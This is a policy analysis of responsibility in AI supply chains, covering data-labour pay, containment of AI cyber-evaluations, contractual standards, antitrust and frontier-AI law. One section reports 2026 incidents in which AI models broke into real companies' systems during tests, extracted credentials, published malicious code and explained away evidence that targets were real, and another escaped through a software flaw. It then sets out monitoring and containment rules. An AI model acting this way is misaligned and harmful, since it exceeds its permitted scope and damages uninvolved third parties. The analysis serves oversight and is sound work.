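Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, has written guidelines for companies that buy data work. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) tested the approach with the nonprofit, and they published the results together in 2022. Under the guidelines, the buying team should choose a payment model that gives every worker more than the local living wage, run a pilot before the full project, pick suitable workers, provide tested instructions, and keep a channel open for workers' questions.

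The guidelines suit the problem because the buyer makes many of these decisions. A pilot, for example, shows how long a task takes. Without one, a data firm may agree to a price per item that looks generous but works out to very little per hour.

A case Time magazine reported in January 2023 shows why addressing only the buyer is not enough. OpenAI had hired the data firm Sama to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, under contracts that paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The Kenyan workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said its rate also had to cover other costs. A buyer that checked only its own payment would have thought it was paying well, so a wage clause has to cover what workers receive and let someone inspect the data firm's payroll.

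Partnership on AI can't penalise a company that ignores its guidelines. In September 2026 the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended mandatory due diligence across the AI supply chain, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Such a law would make some of the guidelines mandatory for buyers.

### Break-ins during outside tests

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during tests by Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv. The internet connection in those tests was open. In a separate case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test OpenAI ran itself, after escaping through an unknown software flaw.

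The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. Irregular supplied the environments. Anthropic's instructions wrongly told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identified six harmful runs among the 141,006 that the company reviewed. In four of them, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a malicious program on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. In the last, Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

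The companies explained the cause differently. Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). OpenAI (2026) also pointed to a misconfigured test environment, but promised to review how it and testing firms agree on isolation, monitoring and stop conditions. Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. It listed precautions either company could have taken, such as checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs, and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

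Irregular acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had unintentionally left internet access on and had failed to notice that its fictional company shared a name with a real website. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, also said that the models had made the error worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* His claim fits badly with the firm's statement that the incident revealed nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour.

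Anthropic's view of the models changed too. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to behave as people intend. By the end of August, it described a security failure and two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. This change matters for assigning the duty because a testing firm can close a connection, but only the developer can retrain the model.

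Deadlines in AI testing have a parallel in the garment industry. Irregular says that a typical evaluation involves thousands of simulations and a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Developers want results before a release, so they probably had some influence on that schedule. Nothing suggests that the deadline caused this error, but a standard that required careful checks without addressing turnaround time would leave the testing firm responsible for making time for them.

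None of the accounts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular cites a standard that made one company responsible for containment. The companies also followed no common rule about disclosure. Irregular told the developers in late July, but the public learned of the four companies' cases over seven weeks, with Google's last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later explained that it had waited for its customers to comment first. This was understandable for a supplier, but it left outsiders relying on each developer's timetable.

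The computer scientist Alan Woodward noted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular's report named nobody responsible for the repairs and gave outsiders no criteria for verifying the improvements.

### Who has claimed the duty since

Anthropic wrote the most detailed rules for containment. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

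- By default, the test environment has no outside connection except to the model itself, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- The tester first has the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and gives boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet").
- A monitor with knowledge of those boundaries watches each run, ends it after a violation and alerts a person.

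Anthropic set this rule as a buyer for its suppliers, but says it follows the same practices internally. It also admits that its own monitoring had missed some tests, chiefly outside ones. However, the rule applies only to companies that test Anthropic's models, so a firm with four customers could have to follow four sets of rules.

On 16 October, three American agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued voluntary guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the most detailed federal advice on securing test environments. It addresses organisations "training or evaluating" highly capable agents, which includes both a developer and the firm it hires for testing. The technical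 controls cover limits on network access and ways to stop an agent quickly, but the document does not assign them to either company. It defines an incident by reference to controls that "the operator" imposed. When a developer's model runs on a testing firm's network, either company could claim that the other was the operator.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance also recommends starting a training run or evaluation only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment. If two organisations are involved, the leaders of each could approve the test because they assume the other organisation has checked the network.

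Australia's government guidance of 12 November, *Securing AI testing environments*, comes closer to assigning the duty clearly. It addresses the leaders of whichever organisation does the testing and warns them against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. But it is only advice, and a developer that sends its model elsewhere for testing could conclude that the guidance applies to someone else.

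Britain's AI Security Institute, a government tester, accepted the duty itself. In a separate test, it had deliberately given models internet access, and some took unauthorised actions against real people and services. The institute says in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work. Responsibility was easier to assign here because the institute had chosen the setting that went wrong. It also has public funding, while a private tester that stops work for two months may lose its customers.

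### One containment clause written three ways

Suppose that a committee wants to prevent another case like Irregular's. It could put the duty on the testing firm:

> The testing organisation shall block all outside connections from the test environment except the one to the model, and shall verify this before each run.

It could put the duty on the developer:

> The developer shall not provide a model with reduced safeguards for an outside test until its own staff have verified that the test environment's only outside connection is to the model.

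Or it could give each company a separate task:

> The testing organisation shall block all outside connections except the one to the model, and shall verify the block before each run. The developer shall independently verify the block before the first run and after any change, and shall monitor every run for attempts to leave the test.

| Duty falls on | Who pays | Who checks | Who answers for a breach |
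|---|---|---|---|
| Testing firm | The testing firm at first; the developer later, if fees rise | The developer, as the customer | The testing firm |
| Developer | The developer, plus the testing firm's time in giving access | An auditor or regulator, from the developer's records | The developer |
| Both | Each pays for its own task | Each checks the other; an auditor can compare their records | Each for its own task |

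The last column depends on a contract or a law, and the hacked company is usually not a party to the contract.

The version that binds the testing firm follows Calabresi's reasoning but runs into Shavell's problem. Irregular has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million, The Indian Express reports. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) gives its reported valuation as $450 million. If a similar firm had $80 million in assets and no insurance, and one unchecked test in 100 caused $500 million of harm, a check that caught nine errors in ten would prevent an average of $4.5 million of harm per test. The firm could lose only $80 million, so the check would save it an average of $720,000 per test. If the check cost $1 million per test, it would be worth the cost to society, but the firm would lose money by doing it.

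Assigning the duty to the developer places it on a company with more to lose. There are also few frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect them all. But the developer would gain a reason to enter the testing firm's systems and the power to delay the test. If early results were embarrassing, it could keep finding fault with the firm's network. Evaluators want protection from this kind of interference. The committee could provide some by limiting the developer's inspection to network connections and to five working days.

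Binding both companies costs more, which is worthwhile only if the potential harm is large enough. With the same numbers but $10 million of harm instead of $500 million, the expected harm per test is $100,000 without a check, $10,000 with one and $1,000 with two, so the second check is worth at most $9,000. With $500 million at stake, it is worth up to $450,000. This assumes that the checks are independent. If the developer only reads the testing firm's certificate, it will repeat any mistake in it. A joint clause should therefore never require that the companies "together ensure" containment, since each could then assume that the other had done the work.

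For dangerous cyber tests, the benefits of the joint version seem to outweigh its drawbacks. It would still need an exception for tests that require internet access. Irregular argues that some simulated attacks become unrealistic without this access, and the AI Security Institute enabled it for a similar reason. The exception could require both companies to approve the access in writing, list the permitted destinations and have a person ready to stop the run.

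The clause should also cover errors discovered later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that testing contracts cover a single engagement, not the tester's underlying infrastructure. If a firm discovers in October that it misconfigured a network in May, each customer needs to know whether its tests used that network. The testing firm would have to record the configuration for every run.

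None of the three versions requires anyone to notify a company attacked by the model. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, objects that the American guidance does not include the victims of such incidents in its named audience. Mitiga has a commercial interest in selling protection to such companies, but two of the three organisations in Anthropic's review did not notice the intrusion until Anthropic told them. The committee could add a sentence requiring whichever company first finds evidence of a break-in to notify the victim within two days, without waiting for its customer or supplier to agree.

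## Making a standard binding by contract

If a developer wrote a committee's containment clause into its contract with a testing firm, the clause would bind the firm. Contracts can give a private standard force quickly, because two companies can sign one without waiting for a legislature. But normally only the parties can sue over a breach, and they can agree to overlook it.

### Who can enforce the standard

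An association can make compliance with a standard a condition of membership and fine or expel members that violate it. Its board or a disciplinary committee usually decides the case. The threat of expulsion works when companies can't do business without belonging, as with a stock exchange. It is weaker when the association depends on fees from a few large members. Expulsion also frees the company from the rules.

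A customer can enforce a purchase contract by withholding payment, claiming damages or leaving, but it has to want to. A bank that has built its customer service around one developer's model might need months to replace the model, so it has a reason to forgive a missing safety test. It has even less reason to act when the test would have protected strangers. The Bangladesh Accord dealt with this by letting unions take brands to arbitration.

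Governments are very large customers, and in the United States private individuals can help enforce their contracts. Defense contractors that handle sensitive information must follow a cybersecurity standard written by NIST. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with such requirements. A former cybersecurity manager had brought the case under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, and he received $2.61 million. But an agency that badly needs a product can still waive the requirement, and a new administration can drop it from future contracts.

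An insurer can charge a careless company more, refuse to cover it or contest its claim. After a ransomware attack in 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers alleged that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The company soon agreed to the cancellation. But insurers often discover noncompliance only after the damage, and if they then refuse to pay, the victims may get nothing. The largest AI developers could also do without insurance, and no insurer is likely to have enough money to cover the catastrophes that frontier safety rules are meant to prevent.

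### How the card networks bind merchants

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is probably the best example of a private standard that binds by contract. Visa released the first version in December 2004, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). The PCI Security Standards Council has maintained the standard since 2006 but doesn't enforce it. The card networks do that through a chain of contracts:

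1. A network such as Visa makes compliance part of its rules for the banks that process merchants' card payments.
2. Each bank requires its merchants to comply and to reimburse it for any penalty the network charges because of them.
3. The merchant signs because it can't accept cards otherwise. It then passes some of the duties on to its own suppliers, such as the company that hosts its payment page.

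A merchant has to demonstrate compliance every year, usually with an outside assessor's report if it is large and a questionnaire if it is small. A bank can charge a fee to merchants that don't. The serious costs come after a theft of card data, when the card network can charge the bank for fraud and replacement cards and the bank can recover the money from the merchant. After hackers broke into the computer network of Genesco, a shoe and clothing retailer, Visa collected about $13.3 million from Genesco's banks. The banks took the money from Genesco, which sued Visa in 2013 to get it back. Genesco had to sue in its banks' place because it had no contract with Visa.

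The final sanction is losing the right to handle cards. In 2005 CardSystems, which processed payments for merchants and had passed an assessment a year earlier, disclosed a break-in that had exposed up to 40 million card accounts. Visa and American Express announced that they would stop letting it process their cards, and its chief executive told Congress that this threatened the company's survival.

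Visa was more lenient with Heartland, a much larger processor that disclosed an even bigger theft in January 2009. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies for a few weeks but let it continue processing, and Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to the banks that issued the cards. Cutting off Heartland would have disrupted payments at well over 100,000 businesses. Some enforcers of an AI standard would have the same difficulty, because cutting off the developers whose models matter most would also disrupt customers the most.

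### Why so few companies comply fully

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, is mandatory for every organisation in Verizon's sample, and nearly all of them had passed an earlier assessment. Yet only 14.3% had every required control in place in 2023, down from 43.4% in 2020.

The timing of the assessments explains much of this. Verizon used interim assessments, which take place several months before the annual one. Companies fix problems before the annual assessment and then let some controls lapse. The contracts encourage this, because a merchant that lapses in March and recovers by its September assessment will usually pay nothing unless attackers breach its systems in the meantime.

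The measure also counts only companies that meet every requirement. Verizon's figures imply about 65 assessments in 2023, each covering roughly 450 requirements. If each requirement had a 99.5% chance of being in place, independently of the others, only about one company in ten would meet them all. On average, the companies were missing 4.5% of the controls, compared with 4.0% in 2020, so the typical company had changed much less than the headline figure suggests. The weakest area was regular security testing, where fewer than half of the companies had everything in place.

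Verizon suggests that preparing for version 4.0 of the standard probably took attention away from the old version in 2023. It also finds that most organisations do only what the text explicitly requires and produce the minimum evidence, often to save money. Verizon sells compliance services, so it benefits from bad news about compliance, and it doesn't claim that its sample is representative. But the figures are good evidence that passing an annual assessment is a poor guide to compliance during the rest of the year.

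An AI contract that requires a certificate only at signing would have the same weakness. It would also need to let the customer test without notice or require the developer to report lapses as they happen.

### AI agreements and the consequences of a breach

The closest thing to a common contract among frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which all its member firms signed in March 2025. In June 2026 the Forum had six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). The agreement covers three kinds of information, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains:

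- flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- threats from people trying to break into or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum also used the agreement to prepare guidance on how models should answer questions that could help both legitimate researchers and attackers. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

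The sharing is voluntary, so a member that discovers a dangerous flaw and doesn't report it has probably not broken the agreement. Such a contract is more likely to restrict what members do with the information they receive. The Forum has published no penalty for a breach, and a commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because companies won't describe a weakness if the recipient can publish it. But the Forum could publish the members' duties and the consequences of a breach without revealing any flaws.

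OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a stricter contract, under which they would stress-test each other's commercially available models. Fladgate reports that each would give the other access through its programming interface and promise not to retain the other's data. Competitors have the skill to find flaws and a commercial reason to look for them. But the agreement would cover only models already on sale, so it couldn't prevent a dangerous release. Either company could sue the other for refusing access, but the public could not. The reported terms don't include a penalty or a duty to fix flaws the other company finds.

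The compliance terms that developers publish mostly bind their customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms require customers to follow usage policies, and each company can suspend a customer that breaks them. Cloud companies that resell the models pass similar rules on to their customers. These terms can stop a business from using a model to write malware, but they don't oblige the developer to test the model before release. A large customer can negotiate such an obligation, or require a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, but these contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many customers have demanded safety tests or what they did when a developer failed to deliver them.

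AIUC-1 is an attempt to tie a standard to insurance. It is the commercial product of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). According to arc42's *AIUC-1*, the standard applies to AI agents that businesses use and covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification involves attacking the agent to see whether it misbehaves and auditing the company's procedures. BSI, a British certification firm that sells this audit, presents the result as independent evidence of safety on its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

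AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. If it certifies a careless company, it may have to pay that company's claims, which gives it a reason to be strict. But it earns money from each certificate now, while the losses may come years later. An insurer also has most reason to prevent the losses its policies cover, so AIUC-1 may help with common failures, such as an agent that leaks customer records or promises refunds the company doesn't owe. It offers much less protection against a rare disaster whose cost exceeds the policy limit. The consequences for a certified company that stops meeting the standard depend on its insurance policy and certification contract, which outsiders normally can't read.

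None of these arrangements has a counterpart to the card networks, whose approval nearly every merchant needs. The big cloud companies come closest, because many businesses use frontier models through them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could agree to offer only models that meet a common safety standard. But all three develop models themselves, so the agreement would shut out competitors, which American antitrust law restricts.

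### When a common safety rule becomes a boycott

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. A boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone, can fall into either group. The Supreme Court has set the limits for safety standards mainly in three cases.

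*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) concerned the American Gas Association's seal of approval for gas burners. Radiant alleged that the association had twice refused its burner the seal after tests that lacked objective standards and were influenced by Radiant's competitors. Gas utilities belonging to the association then refused to supply gas for burners without the seal, which in effect banned Radiant's burner. The Supreme Court held that Radiant could sue even though it was only one small manufacturer.

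In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a competitor misused the process for interpreting a standard. Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler when the water ran low. An executive of the leading manufacturer was vice-chairman of the committee in charge of that part of the society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and its chairman wrote a reply suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. His company's salespeople then showed the reply to customers. The Court held the society liable because the volunteers appeared to speak for it, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. A body that lets a developer's employee interpret a safety test for a rival's model risks the same liability.

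*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its code, which many governments adopted as law. Steel-pipe makers recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. The steel companies argued that they had only been trying to influence legislation, which the law protects. The Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest. It accepted that private safety standards can benefit consumers if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested companies from biasing the result.

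Expelling a member isn't automatically a boycott either. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court held that expelling a member from a purchasing cooperative is per se illegal only if the cooperative has market power or controls something the member needs to compete. The Frontier Model Forum could therefore probably expel a member for breaking a reasonable safety rule. The legal risk would rise if customers or cloud companies then agreed to drop the expelled company.

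A safety purpose doesn't excuse every restraint on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety and said this argument belonged in Congress. The decision is a serious obstacle for AI companies that want to slow down together on the grounds that racing is dangerous.

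| What developers might agree to do | Likely position under existing law |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of an attack or flaw | Usually lawful |
| Write a common test and publish the results | Usually lawful if the test has a technical basis and rivals can't control the outcome |
| Refuse to deal with a company that fails | Possibly an illegal boycott, especially if the company can't compete without them |
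| Slow development or delay releases together | Risky, because it resembles an agreement to limit output |

A 2004 law gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government of its activities in advance pays only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, a body must work openly, balance the interests involved and offer appeals. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not qualify if its three founders write the rules in private.

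### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown of AI development in September 2026 and wrote that the American government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded a few days later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

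OpenAI thought the waiver unnecessary. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Officials from both parties took a similar view, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, suggested that existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the job under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

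They are right about most technical cooperation. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the Forum's agreement mostly covers such information. But the 2014 statement was about things like malware signatures, and Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Lehane was defending conversations about safety, and an agreement to slow down would need a different defence.

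The companies' request may also have become broader than Amodei's wording. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

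On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents, and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company would not wait for an exemption, and the plaintiffs present this as evidence of intent. They want triple damages and an injunction.

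The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, because a company may legally slow down on its own, even if it hopes rivals will follow. Each developer had its own reasons for caution after the break-ins. The complaint's theory discourages openness, because executives who discuss a slowdown in public are supplying evidence against themselves. This supports Amodei's point that the law needs clarifying, whatever one thinks of his solution.

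Guidance from the antitrust agencies would help with the easier cases. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, complained. When the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines, the institute urged them to cover AI safety, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked for clearer rules on standards and safety testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has also called for clearer protection for companies that share information. A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

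But an agency's answer doesn't stop consumers or competitors from suing, so it would not have prevented the California case. A full exemption needs a statute. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already have the tools to ease the laboratories' fears. One possible tool is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for actions under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and the attorney general has approved. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The government takes part in the meetings, and the defence covers only actions within the agreement.

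An arrangement like this could satisfy Amodei's request for a narrow waiver and address some of Ferguson's concerns. It would suit an agreement to delay models with a specific dangerous capability until they pass a test, particularly if the test had an end date and applied to the largest developers as strictly as to their rivals. It would be much less suited to an open-ended promise to develop AI more slowly, because nobody could say when the companies had done enough and had to resume competing.

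## Making a standard binding by law

Unlike a contract, a statute can bind a developer that would never have agreed to it. Legislators usually attach a legal effect to a technical standard rather than copy its text into a statute. The weakest effect is a duty to disclose which standards a company follows. Stronger laws let a company use its compliance with the standard as evidence in court, or require regulators to presume that a compliant company has obeyed the law. In the strongest arrangement, which so far exists only outside AI, an agency approves a private body's rules and the whole industry has to follow them.

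### Disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name a standard. A developer that explained why it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 would probably satisfy this clause.

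The duty to comply with the framework has more force, because a developer that promises to follow a particular testing standard before every release and then skips the test breaks the law, even though the standard was voluntary. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which can be up to $1 million. Unfortunately, penalizing broken promises gives developers a reason to promise less and to keep their promises vague. A developer can also loosen its framework without official approval if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

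SB 53 can also make federal guidance binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least about as strict as the state's. If a developer then chooses to follow that document, any failure to meet it violates California law. An industry consortium's text wouldn't qualify unless a federal agency adopted it. Illinois has a broader version of this rule, but the federal document must also match the state's requirements for risk assessments and outside audits (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

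New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar clause about standards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's financial regulator may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed", a broad power that California did not give its agency. The regulator could specify what an adequate account of standards must contain. Whether it could require a particular standard is less clear, because the Act requires developers to explain their approach. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill that the legislature passed in 2025.

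The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, comes closer to a licence. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. New York has a similar rule. The statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no test results. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about that much every minute.

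Disclosure laws are a reasonable start when there is no agreed test. California's legislators found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Legislators may be able to use the new reports as evidence for writing stricter rules. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions to reflect, among other things, "widely accepted national and international standards", but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations.

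### Compliance as evidence of reasonable care

A company sued over an accident often points to the industry practice it followed. American courts consider this evidence but can still find the company careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because neither had a working radio to receive weather forecasts. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

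California now has a similar rule for AI audits. Under a law the governor signed in September, a state agency will identify standards for auditing AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit that followed one of these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the audit to the jury, and the plaintiff can reply that the standard was lax or that the auditor missed the fault. Failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself, and the law doesn't require any company to have an audit.

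An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI publishes a testing standard, that standard could gain legal effect under this law, perhaps on the advice of engineers who work for the authority's members. The agency has until January 2028 to finish its criteria.

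Other states give companies more protection. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a full defence against some data-breach claims if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised standard. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's AI risk-management guidance or a similar framework.

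If compliance with a standard counts only as evidence, a jury can still decide that the standard was too weak. If compliance is a full defence, the victim loses even when the standard was too weak. A full defence therefore gives companies a strong reason to adopt a standard, but also a reason to keep it undemanding. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harm.

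### Presumption of conformity and the EU's powers

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. In a dispute, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authority. A company that follows only a cybersecurity standard still has to prove that its system is accurate.

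In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects by April 2025, a deadline the drafters missed. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because the EU AI Act regulates individual AI systems. They also had to turn broad aims, such as protecting fundamental rights, into testable requirements. In October 2025 the two organisations gave the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts and agreed that texts could go straight to publication after a successful enquiry vote.

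In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because companies lacked the standards, and the EU later postponed them. If a committee never delivers a standard, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" that give the same presumption of conformity. This possibility may make the drafters work faster, although the Commission would need much of the same expertise to write them.

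The 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models, so frontier developers have the code of practice instead. Article 56 provides for the code, and Articles 53 and 55 let a company rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but signing it does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission could have imposed common rules if the code had been late or inadequate. This gave developers a reason to accept a text they had helped to shape. The Commission can also formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU.

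Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. It can:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so
- require a company to reduce a serious systemic risk
- require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- impose a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

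The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

These fines are for breaching the Act, not the code, so a company that skipped one of the code's outside tests would not automatically be fined. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine, which presumably helps signatories that kept them.

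Legislatures outside the EU can use the code too. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer meet one of its duties under the bill by voluntarily agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act.

### Australia's plan and the proposals in Congress

The Australian plan of November 2026 would impose its duties directly. Piper Alderman lists six things that frontier companies would have to do:

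- maintain security controls during development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change

The last duty could make future standards binding automatically, depending on who updates them and what "respond" means. If Australia's law referred to the latest edition of an ISO standard, foreign companies and committees could change Australian duties by voting for a new edition. Australian regulations normally refer to an outside document only as it stood when the regulation took effect, unless the parent statute allows otherwise. The drafters will have to choose between citing a fixed edition, which will go out of date, and citing the latest one, which outsiders can change.

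A parliamentary committee had recommended all six duties in October. It also wanted to limit how authorities could use a developer's voluntary reports in enforcement action against that developer. The announcement did not mention this protection. Without it, companies have a reason to report as little as the law allows.

Congress is at an earlier stage. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill in September 2025. It would prohibit the release of an advanced AI system unless its developer took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027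 will lapse.

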